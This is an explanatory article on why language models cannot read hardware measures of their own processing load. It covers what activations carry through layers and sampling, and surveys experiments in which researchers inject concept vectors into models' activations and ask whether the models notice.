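# Why language models cannot read their own processing load, and what follows for self-monitoring and oversight

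## What processing load is and who records it

A language model's processing load consists of the resources that a computation uses (arithmetic operations, tokens, time, memory, and energy) and statistics of the numbers that the computation produces along the way. The servers that run a model log many of these quantities automatically. Engineers call such logs telemetry, meaning measurements of a running system that go to the people or programs monitoring it. The model receives none of these measurements unless someone puts them into its input, which matters when people ask a model about its own processing and act on the answer.

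Suppose a user asks a model for a short program and then asks how hard the model worked on it. The server might hold a record like the sample in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, which shows 75 input tokens (words or pieces of words) and 1,186 output tokens. Of the output tokens, 1,024 were reasoning tokens, which the model generates before its answer and the user cannot read, leaving 162 for the rest of the output. The server can also record time and memory use. *Production Metrics*, the documentation for vLLM, a program for running models, lists the seconds a request waited in the queue, the seconds spent processing the prompt, the seconds spent generating the answer, and the share of cache memory in use.

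When the model answers a follow-up question, it has only its context, the text it has to continue. In the set-up that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.5, the server discards reasoning tokens between turns, so the context contains the request, the visible answer and the new question, but not the 1,024 reasoning tokens or their count. Newer models can keep the reasoning. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, documents a setting for GPT-5.6 and later that includes reasoning from earlier turns. The model can then use its old reasoning to answer, but it still has no token count or record of the time taken. If it answers "That one took me some thought", this may be true, but it isn't based on the log.

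### How a model produces a token

A token is the unit in which a model takes input and produces output. A forward pass is one run of the network from the input tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. Activations are the numbers the network computes during the pass, while its weights (or parameters) stay fixed after training. The network consists of layers, blocks of arithmetic that run one after another. They pass information through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

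Inside a layer, attention lets one position use information from earlier ones. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier position, and mixes in the earlier positions' "value" vectors according to how well their keys match the query. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the server caches them instead of recomputing them. The other half of a layer is a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. A mixture-of-experts model has many such networks (the experts) in a layer instead of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, a step called expert routing.

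After the last layer, the model produces an output distribution, which gives one probability for every token in the vocabulary. Sampling picks a token from it, usually with some randomness, and appends the token to the context for the next pass. The model processes all the prompt's tokens together in one pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that every generated token adds a further pass, which has to wait for the one before. The harness is the software that runs the model's tool calls and decides what enters its context. A server's reading reaches the model as text only if the harness or the user adds it to the context.

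### Two kinds of load

Operations, tokens, seconds, memory and energy are hardware and accounting quantities that describe a job from outside. Companies record them because they pay for them. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that relays requests between a company's applications and several model vendors. It writes one record per request, with the tokens and cost, even when the connection drops partway through. Vendors keep their own records too, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both report reasoning tokens in a separate field.

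Activation statistics describe the computation from inside. Examples are the size of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), its sparsity (the share of entries at or near zero), the experts that the router chose, and the entropy of the output distribution. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. For probabilities p₁, p₂, … it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is 0 bits when one token has all the probability, 1 bit when two tokens have half each, and larger when many continuations are live.

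All of these numbers are computed during the pass or follow directly from numbers that are, but serving software doesn't keep most of them. *The Model's Tell* (2026) compared detectors for attacks that try to extract a model's hidden context. Two of the detectors needed internal signals that vLLM does not expose by default, so the researchers had to run a second copy of the 8-billion-parameter target model to read them. Log-probabilities of tokens are easier to get. vLLM also counts requests whose output scores contain invalid numbers, and few if any of its standard metrics measure anything closer to the inside of the network.

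### What one token costs

A widely used estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, a forward pass takes roughly

C ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

operations, where N is the number of parameters without the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors, and width is that of the residual stream. The 2 in front of N reflects how matrix multiplication works: each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as *CWM* (2025) spells out. The second term is the price of attention, which has to compare the current token with the ones before it.

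For a dense model with 8 billion parameters, which uses all its weights on every token, the first term is about 16 billion operations. This figure is approximate because a model's stated size usually includes its embedding tables. With the shape of Llama 3 8B, the second term is 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 operations for each token of context, or 0.26 billion at 1,000 tokens and 2.6 billion at 10,000. At about 61,000 tokens, attention takes as many operations as all the weights together. Kaplan and colleagues worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens, so they could leave the second term out of their training estimates.

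The constant in the attention term depends partly on how the operations are counted. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Kaplan's 2 with the 4 of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). Attention multiplies queries with keys and then the resulting weights with values, and each multiplication contributes 2, for a total of 4. But a token can attend only to what precedes it, which halves the work over a whole sequence and brings the average down to 2. For the newest token at the end of a long context, 4 is more accurate. With either constant, the cost depends on how much text there is, and the formula has no term for the difficulty of the next token.

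So at a given position the model uses the same amount of computation, 16 billion operations plus the attention term, for the "York" that follows "New" as for the first digit of a long multiplication. This is true of ordinary transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) treats it as waste.

A dense model therefore has to generate more tokens to put more work into a problem. If an 8-billion-parameter model had produced the sample answer above, its 1,024 reasoning tokens would have taken about 16 trillion operations and the remaining 162 tokens under 3 trillion, not counting attention. The effort setting that OpenAI offers developers also changes the number of tokens. Lower effort means fewer tokens, and at any setting the models use fewer on simpler tasks. OpenAI has kept this description in the newer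 text of its guide, which covers GPT-6.2.

Memory use also grows with the length of the text. For each token, Llama 3 8B stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each in every layer, which adds 65,536 numbers to the cache. At two bytes per number, that is 131 kilobytes per token, so the 1,261 tokens of the sample exchange would take up about 165 megabytes, regardless of their topic.

### Designs that vary the cost

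Mixture-of-experts models separate model size from the compute used per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion on each token, because its router picks two of eight experts. Compute per token depends on the 13 billion active parameters, while memory has to hold all 47 billion. The router changes which experts run but not how many. The Chinese-language survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard design therefore gives every token the same amount of expert computation, regardless of difficulty.

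Some newer models vary the amount of computation per token. LongCat-Flash, which the Meituan LongCat Team described in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), includes "zero-computation" experts that return their input unchanged. The router picks a fixed number of experts for every token, so a token needs less computation when more of its experts are zero-computation ones. The model uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion of its 560 billion parameters per token, or roughly 37 to 63 billion operations by the 2N rule. During training, a controller adjusts the router to keep the average near 27 billion parameters. A smaller related model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, uses between 2.9 and 4.5 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters per token, according to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026).

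The LongCat team's statistics suggest that the number of active experts is a poor measure of effort. In the first layer, function words, numbers and punctuation get less computation, as one might expect. But across benchmarks, English tokens consistently got more computation than Chinese or mathematical ones, though few people would consider English prose harder than mathematics.

Early-exit designs run fewer layers for some tokens instead. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) lets a token leave the network at an intermediate layer once a confidence measure passes a threshold. Raposo and colleagues let tokens skip individual blocks and rejoin later. In one of their best configurations, every second block processes only 12.5% of the tokens, and the rest pass along the residual stream unchanged. The designers fix the total compute in advance, and the network learns how to distribute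 it.

Harder text can take longer to generate even when the main model's computation per pass doesn't depend on difficulty. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. The draft model usually predicts easy tokens correctly, so easy passages are generated faster. The server logs how many proposed tokens the large model accepted, but the large model doesn't receive that number either.

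The table sorts the quantities by who holds them. "From text" means that a reader could work out the quantity from the visible text, without the weights or the logs.

| Quantity | Where someone can record it | Does it enter the forward pass? | From text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and visible output tokens | Usage record, server log | The tokens do; the tally does not | Yes, by counting or estimating |
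| Reasoning tokens | Separate field of the usage record | While they remain in the context | Only a guess from the task |
| Arithmetic operations | Analysts calculate them from model size and token counts | No | Roughly, for a dense model of known size |
| Elapsed seconds | Server log | No, unless someone supplies timestamps | Only a guess; depends on hardware |
| Queue and other users' requests | Server log | No | No |
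| Cache memory | Server log | The cached vectors do; the memory reading does not | Own share, if the architecture is known; not the server's total |
| Energy | Power meters on chips or racks | No | No |
| Vector size and sparsity | Instrumented copy of the model | Yes, as properties of the activations | No |
| Expert routing | Instrumented copy of the model | Yes, through the chosen experts' results | Mostly no |
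| Entropy of the output distribution | Token probabilities, where the server returns them | It arises at the end of the pass; the next pass gets only the sampled token | Partly, from how open the continuation is |

Routing is marked "mostly no" because DeepSeek-V4 is a partial exception. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that in the model's first few layers, a fixed hash function assigns experts by the token's ID number. Anyone who has the function and the text can therefore list those experts without running the model. In the later layers, the router uses activations.

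### The two claims

That a language model cannot read its own processing load is really two claims, and they rest on different facts.

A model has no sensor for hardware quantities. Elapsed time, free memory and power draw are not inputs to any step of the forward pass. According to Garikaparthi's *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), a model has learned from its training data how long tasks take people, and its prompt may contain the current time, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time since it began generating. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through a remote service with network delay, or 20 on a consumer graphics card running a compressed version of the model. Identical weights produce the same activations on a fast chip and a slow one, apart from small rounding differences, so even a perfect reading of the activations could not recover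 the seconds. *Architectural Introspection, Hardware Introspection* (2025) imagines asking a model whether its chip is overheating and slowing down, and gives the obvious reply as "How would it even do that?" Training on more text does not give a model these measurements, so somebody has to supply them.

A model also has no reliable trained read-out for its internal states, although the signal for one exists. Later layers compute on what earlier layers produced, so a network could in principle put some property of its activations into words. Normalisation between layers and the selection of a single token from the output distribution remove part of that signal. Ordinary training does little to teach this skill, since the training text carries no labels for the state of the network processing it. Some models do report a little about their internal states under some conditions. Garikaparthi,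 summing up that research in passing, calls the abilities "narrow and brittle".

Research on the second claim depends on distinguishing what a model reports from what its activations contain. A self-report is a statement in a model's output about its own state or processing. It can be correct without drawing on that state. For example, a model's report that a problem is hard may be based on the problem's wording, which any reader could judge. A report shows privileged access only if it uses information about the internal state that nobody could recover from the visible text alone. To test whether the activations contain such information, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict one property, such as whether the answer in progress is correct. A probe that succeeds on new cases is good evidence that the activations carry the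 property, although the model's own statements may not use it.

Token counts fall between the two claims. The network receives no count, but the tokens themselves are in the context, so a model can roughly estimate their number. Once the server has dropped the reasoning tokens, as it does between turns in the GPT-5.5 set-up, the model can base its estimate only on the 162 tokens that remain.

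## What a forward pass can read of itself

A quantity can affect a model's report only if changing it changes some activation or token before the report is finished. A causal test for this compares two runs that differ in the quantity but use the same input text and the same random numbers for sampling. If every activation and token is the same in both runs until the report is finished, the reports are the same too, so the difference in the quantity did not affect them.

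No prompt or training can teach a network to read a quantity that changes nothing inside it. A quantity that does change something leaves a trace somewhere in the network, but the network may not turn that trace into a correct statement.

A report can also correlate with a quantity without depending on it. Long answers take longer to generate, so a model can often guess which of two answers took more time by comparing their lengths. It would make the same guess if the server had stalled for a minute during the shorter one.

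Reports about internal states raise the same problem. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes experiments in which a researcher changes a model's internal state and the model's report changes to match, but the change in state may not have caused the change in the report. If a model fine-tuned to take risks then calls itself risk-seeking, the fine-tuning may have taught it that description along with the habit. Comsa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, quoted in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, therefore requires a causal process that links the internal state to the report. The post adds that this definition is plausible only once someone specifies what kind of process is required.

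*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a case where a model could work out labels based on its own activations from the text alone, without reading those activations. In an earlier experiment, Ji-An and colleagues had computed a number from a model's activations on each of several hundred short sentences, sorted the numbers into two groups, and shown that the model could learn from examples in its prompt to predict the group for new sentences. Singh and colleagues gave simple classifiers only the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for the words before any layer has run, and the classifiers matched or beat the model. They then defined the groups by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell to roughly what it would get by always naming the larger group.

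### Up through the layers and forward through the text

Activations pass information up through the layers at one position and, through attention, forward to later positions, but never down to lower layers. For example, in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, layers 21 to 32 can read the result of layer 20 at the 100th token while processing that same token, because the result is now part of the residual stream. Each of these layers also turns the stream into keys and values, which its own attention can look up from the 101st token onward. At the 101st token, layers 1 to 20 can't read the result, even though the server computed it before they started. It affects them only if it changed which token the model produced.

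In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist traces this restriction to training. The whole text is available during training, so the model processes all positions at once, layer by layer. If layer 1 at one token needed the result of layer 20 at the previous token, it would have to wait for it, and the positions could no longer run in parallel. As a result, a later position can look up low-layer results early in its own pass, with most of its layers still to come, but little computation has gone into those results. It can look up high-layer results, which have had more computation, only near the end, when few layers remain.

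Each time a layer reads an earlier result, the information moves up at least one layer, so in a 32-layer model a chain of activations can be at most 32 layers long, however many positions it crosses. This limits self-reports. If a property of the computation first becomes explicit in layer 28, only four layers remain to detect it, turn it into a judgement and choose a word. After the model produces a token, the next pass starts at the first layer with that token as input. If the token is "unsure", all 32 layers can work with that word, but not with the state that led to it.

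Within these limits, the architecture allows a model to use its earlier states, and information can take many routes from one state to a later one. Between layer 10 at one token and layer 13 two tokens later, information has three attention steps to move two positions, which it can do in six ways (both positions in one of the three steps, or one position in each of two steps). Between layer 10 and layer 30 a hundred tokens later, there are more than 10²¹ routes. A single step does lose some information. In Llama 3 8B, the values that one layer stores for a token consist of 1,024 numbers, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream.

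As nostalgebraist points out, running a text through the network all at once is the same computation as running it through token by token. The server needs successive passes to generate 1,024 tokens but can read the same tokens in a single pass, and the activations are identical apart from rounding. The number of passes therefore fails the causal test. So does the difference between text the model wrote and text it received, unless markers in the context or the style of the text reveal the source.

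This equivalence holds only while the preceding text stays the same. When the server drops reasoning tokens between turns, it also drops their keys and values. The activations over the visible answer depended on that reasoning, so a standard transformer has to recompute them from the shortened context. When the user in the earlier example asks how hard the program was to write, the states the model can attend to over the remaining 162 tokens have been computed with the finished program already in context and no reasoning before it, so they differ from the states it had while writing the program.

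### What survives sampling

The next pass receives a single token in place of the whole output distribution. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 in one run and 0.40 in another, where "Lyon" gets 0.35. If sampling picks "Paris" both times, the next pass receives the same input token. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so one token can carry at most 17 bits. The residual stream at one position has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits.

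Some of what produced the probabilities survives. The two runs must have differed somewhere in the residual stream, and the keys and values at that position preserve part of the difference. They don't preserve all of it, because layer 32 computes its keys and values from layer 31's output, and whatever layer 32 then adds to the stream goes only into the output distribution. A later position therefore has to reconstruct the probability of "Paris" from an unfinished version of the computation.

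The layers cannot reconstruct the next-token distribution exactly. Turning a residual stream into a distribution means multiplying its 4,096 numbers by a table with a column for every token in the vocabulary. This takes about half a billion multiplications, and the network does it only once per pass, at the very end, to get the next token. To track entropy, the layers would need a shortcut, such as a direction in the residual stream along which the value grows as the distribution spreads out. Attention could then carry that value forward. The architecture allows a network to learn this, so entropy passes the causal test, but only through states that correlate with it.

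The random draw is harder to trace because the random number that picked "Paris" never enters the network. A later layer could infer an unlikely draw only by comparing the token that appeared with a reconstruction of the model's earlier predictions. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, also acts after the last layer and leaves no trace except the tokens.

### Normalisation and the size of a vector

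The size of an activation vector looks like a good candidate for an internal gauge of load, since it is a single number and exists at every position. But most current models, Llama 3 among them, rescale the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward block reads it. The usual method is RMSNorm. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives its code, which in mathematical notation is

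norm(x) = w · x / √(mean of xᵢ²)

where w is a set of weights that stay fixed after training. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.)

If a residual stream has only two numbers and w is 1, then for (3, 4) the mean of the squares is 12.5, its root is about 3.54, and the normalised vector is (0.85, 1.13). For (30, 40), the mean is 1,250 and the root is about 35.4, so the normalised vector is again (0.85, 1.13). A block that reads either stream receives the same input, so the tenfold difference in size doesn't affect the block's output.

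The block then adds its output to the original stream, not to the normalised copy. If the output is (1, 0), the streams become (4, 4) and (31, 40). The short vector has turned by about 8 degrees and the long one by less than 1, so they no longer point in the same direction. The next block normalises them to (1, 1) and (0.87, 1.12) and so receives different inputs. These inputs reflect the sizes of the original vectors, but only indirectly, because adding the same output turns a longer vector less.

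A network could use this to measure vector size. If an early layer always writes a 1 into a spare third coordinate, the streams become (3, 4, 1) and (30, 40, 1), and after normalisation the third coordinate is 0.34 in one case and 0.035 in the other. Any higher layer can read the overall size from that coordinate, because normalisation preserves the ratios between coordinates. Normalisation removes the size from each individual read, but a network can recover it by learning a comparison. The experiments on artificially altered activations partly address whether trained networks learn to do this.

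### Time, power and other people's requests

Elapsed time and power draw fail the causal test, since a slow chip performs the same arithmetic as a fast one. Free memory also fails, as long as the server has enough to run the job unchanged. But a model has a slim chance of answering some of the hardware questions listed in *Architectural Introspection, Hardware Introspection*, such as whether it runs on one device or several, because hardware can affect how its calculations are rounded. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size (the number of requests that a server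 processes together), the number of graphics chips or their version can noticeably change a model's responses. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, since a small difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain of thought.

Thinking Machines Lab explains how other people's requests can affect the arithmetic in a language model's forward pass. The forward pass normally adds its numbers in a fixed order, and the same batch gives the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common explanation that answers vary because the cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. But the order of additions can change with the size of the batch, which depends on the server's load. When there are many requests, each core can handle whole sums on its own, but when there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several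 cores and combines the parts at the end. The server's load can therefore change the last digits of the activations.

The effect can change the visible text. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports Thinking Machines Lab's figures for 1,000 answers that the model Qwen3-235B gave to one prompt, always taking the most probable token. In theory the answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times.

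So batch size passes the causal test, but a network is unlikely to be able to use it as a rough clock, even though a busy server is also a slow one. Rounding does not consistently push an activation up when the server is busy and down when it is quiet, because the direction of the error depends on the numbers in the sum, and therefore on the text. To recognise the error, the network would also need the result of the same sum in another order, and it has only one result. Engineers can remove the effect altogether with software that keeps the order of additions the same at every batch size, as Thinking Machines Lab set out to do.

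Expert routing is where rounding can have a visible effect inside the network. If a router scores two experts almost equally, a difference in the last digit decides which one runs. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes that routing can therefore vary with the other sequences in the batch, and found that models trained to report which experts they used were guessing when the scores were nearly tied.

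### Why training does not supply a read-out

Vector size, entropy and routing all leave traces that a network could learn to put into words. Ordinary training gives it little reason to. In next-token training the loss at each position is

−log p(next token | tokens so far)

and the correct next token comes from a text that existed before the pass began. Suppose the text reads "I wasn't sure about this". The label for the word after "wasn't" is "sure" whether the network's own distribution at that moment is sharp or flat. At no point does training show the network a statement about its current state together with the state itself. In Geiping's account, which covers the later stages of training as well, models never observe their internal states directly and can learn only implicit associations with them.

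Some of those associations may be useful. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that a model has little to gain from introspection, because its job is to predict text that other systems wrote. A commenter called this an oversimplification, since the web is full of people describing their own thoughts. Those descriptions are about people's states, but some questions are hard for both people and models, so a network could lower its loss slightly by using its own uncertainty to predict when a writer will hedge. Training could therefore produce a partial read-out that works where the model's difficulties resemble those of human writers and fails elsewhere. Geiping also cites a finding by Macar and colleagues that some awareness of altered activations may emerge later, from preference training on unrelated data.

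Models get more practice at predicting their own outputs, and this skill can easily be mistaken for knowledge of their internals. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) distinguishes the two. It calls computing facts about what the model will write "policy introspection", and computing facts that require its parameters or activations "mechanistic introspection". In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to begin its answers with randomly chosen words. They then gave it a question and asked what its first word would probably be. The model became better at naming the word it had learned to produce, though it had never seen that kind of query in training.

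The model may have done this simply by beginning to answer the question inside the query, and the experimenters had limited its output to the 50 possible words. Comparing about ten models without such fine-tuning, Naphade and colleagues also found that models on average predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). One would expect an advantage in predicting outputs, because training acts directly on them. The same researchers call mechanistic introspection very limited even in large models, though they left measuring it to future work.

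Training a model to report its internal states requires labels from the same forward pass that the training step uses, because labels recorded earlier go out of date. Suppose a company logs the entropy at a million positions and adds sentences such as "the entropy here was 2.1 bits" to the training data. Every training step changes the weights, and with them the entropies, so the logged values soon stop matching the model's own. Geiping argues that the model can then reduce its loss only by guessing the old value from the surrounding words, so it learns which texts tend to produce high entropy instead of learning to read its own state. The models Geiping trained with same-pass labels did learn to report some of their internal states.

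### Using a state and describing it

One can object that this overstates the difficulty. A language model computes only on its hidden states (its activations). If every word it produces depends on them, it seems odd to claim that it lacks access to them.

Singh and colleagues accept the premise and reply with a comparison from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory. A program with reflection can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. In Python, for instance, x + 1 uses the value of x, while type(x) returns the kind of value x is, such as a whole number or a piece of text. A program made up entirely of expressions like x + 1 depends on x at every step but cannot report what kind of value x is. All transformers use their hidden states, but it is disputed whether they also represent those states as states, the way type(x) describes x.

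Singh and colleagues describe a condition beyond privileged access that they call second-order computation. The report has to come from a representation about another representation, for example "my answer was produced by guessing". Taking a hidden state as input isn't enough, since every layer does that. When a model labels a film review as negative, it computes the label from its hidden states, and nobody concludes that it is introspecting on how it represents sentiment.

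A model's report about itself can draw on privileged access without describing the model's processing. Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers, and the models did this better than other models that had learned about the same behaviour. A model could succeed at this by working out its answer internally and then reading the property off the answer. This access is privileged because no outsider could get that answer from the prompt, but the model has represented only the answer and nothing about the process that led to it.

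The hardest case for the distinction comes from Singh and colleagues themselves. They propose a network that follows a simple rule and produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some vector exceeds a threshold. The spare-coordinate gauge described above could drive this rule. If tampering usually makes vectors larger, the sentence will usually be true, and it will depend causally on the state it describes. But Singh and colleagues deny that this shows self-monitoring. They compare it to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the bend a representation of temperature adds little unless something uses the bend as a stand-in for temperature.

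The rule and a genuine monitor can produce the same sentences, so accuracy can't show which one produced them. Singh and colleagues suggest looking at how the internal signal behaves. If it represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality and not only to large vectors. Other parts of the network should also use it, for example to hedge an answer when the signal is high. Experimenters can also test whether the signal responds to tampering or to vector size, by making vectors large without tampering and by tampering without making them large.

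The argument has gaps, and its proponents point out several of them. They offer no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another: the information it carries, its function, a match in structure, or how other processes use it. Their experiments show that the results they examined don't establish this ability, not that models lack it. They also exclude models with special fine-tuning because such training may install a mechanism for one task, which leaves open what to call that mechanism if it works.

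*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) remarks that a model with a very efficient way of finding the value of a single neuron would intuitively not count as introspecting, probably because the state is too low-level. Most activation statistics are low-level in the same sense. On this view, a model could report the size of its vectors correctly every time without introspecting. An engineer studying processing load could still use those reports, provided that they track the vectors when someone changes them without changing the text.

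## Whether models report changes made to their activations

An experimenter can change a model's activations while the input text stays the same, and then ask the model whether anything happened. Researchers call such a change a perturbation. Most often they add a vector to the residual stream at one layer,

h ← h + αv

where h is the stream at a token position, v is a direction and α sets the strength. The layers above compute with the altered stream, and attention carries the effects to later positions. The prompt is the same with and without the perturbation. A model whose answers track it must therefore be using something inside the network, as long as it answers before the perturbation has changed any text that it can read.

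Because the results would mean very little without a comparison, some trials are sham runs, in which the experimenter asks the same question but leaves the model's activations unchanged.

### Why the rate of "yes" answers is not enough

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct whether anything had altered its computation. The model said yes on 94.9% of the altered trials and 89.5% of the sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct denied any change on every trial that Ferrara could score, altered or not.

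To separate detection from a habit of saying yes, researchers compare the hit rate H (the share of altered trials with a "yes") with the false-alarm rate F (the share of sham runs with a "yes"). One measure is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. Another is AUROC, the probability that a random altered trial gets a higher detection score than a random sham run, with ties counting as half. For plain yes-or-no answers it comes to

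AUROC = ½ + (H − F)/2

A model that always answers yes has H = F = 1. Its detection rate is perfect, but its d′ is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for guessing. Mistral's two rates give an AUROC of 0.527, based on only 74 pairs of trials. In an experiment with 3,646 pairs, the AUROC fell to 0.501.

Experimenters can also avoid the problem by forcing a choice. They alter one of two sentences and ask the model which one, so a model that always answers "A" is right half the time.

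### Naming an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added vectors representing words to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. To get the vector for "bread", for example, he recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the answer.

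A model under this kind of injection tends to start writing about the concept, so after a few sentences it could identify the concept from its own output. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. With the best injection strength and the best layer (about two thirds of the way through the model), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the models in public use claimed to detect anything, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A general tendency to say yes therefore cannot explain the Opus models' successes.

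Lindsey checked some mundane explanations for these reports. The vectors might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so he injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The rate of "yes" answers did not rise. The model might also claim a detection only because doing so let it talk about the concept, so he told it to name any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Vectors in random directions had to be much longer before the model detected any of them, and even then it detected only 9 in 100.

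The result depends on how one asks. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, injection raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised an injected concept. Models with only pretraining often reported injections that had not happened, and none reported real injections at a higher rate. Lindsey also warns that when a model correctly detects an injection, most of the further detail it gives may be made up. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected pattern as "overly intense", which the experiment cannot confirm.

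### Asking after the perturbation has ended

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection is still running while the model answers, so it can directly affect the words of the answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while the model processed a prewritten first exchange. They used layers 21 to 42 of the 64 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After removing the vector, they asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, started its reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" coming next. The injection could affect that probability only through the keys and values cached from the first exchange.

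At first, an injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It explained how cached states reach later computation and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document in the prompt, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. The document changed neither the weights nor the injection, so the test with the original prompt had failed to detect most of the model's sensitivity.

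The model did better with a vague question than with an accurate one. When asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it reached 68% accuracy without any document (averaging its accuracy with and without an injection) and 84% after meaningless filler text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede that the model could answer this question from the lingering effect of the concept, without being aware that someone had put it there. When they falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights, its accuracy with the explanatory document was 84%, compared with 70% under the true description. The model evidently could not tell what kind of intervention it was reporting.

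The same document affected other models differently. With it, Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6%, higher than the smaller Qwen, while Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 75.2% without it to 37.9%. A developer who tested only one prompt could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a model.

The controls rule out a general push towards "yes". Injection shifted the answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, and noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect on the question about injection. But on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 points, and under some prompts it was larger than the shift on the question about injection. Injection may partly work by changing answers that were already uncertain.

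### Knowing that something happened, and what it was

Lindsey required a model to both detect the injection and name the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated his experiment but measured the two separately, using 821 concepts and two of the largest models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. For Llama the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in any sham run, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

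Qwen answered "apple" in 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong identifications, and "apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whatever concept had been injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, one would expect near misses, such as "ocean" for an injected "river". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess what it was. They attribute correct answers to the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to produce the concept's word.

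Two further experiments support these claims. One made the model say the injected word at the start of the conversation, where it would otherwise have said "Ok". In Qwen, this raised correct naming of the word by up to 17.7 percentage points, but detection of the injection by at most 11.4. The other experiment stopped the injection before the model began to answer, and correct naming fell sharply.

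Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that points the other way. After the injection had ended, they gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. They recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17, from the digits' probabilities near the top of the network. This method identified "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". Because the answer was a digit, the result cannot be explained by the injection making the concept's word more likely to be written. But a representation of programming that remains in the cache could make "programming" stand out in the list, whether or not the model has detected that it was injected. Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it.

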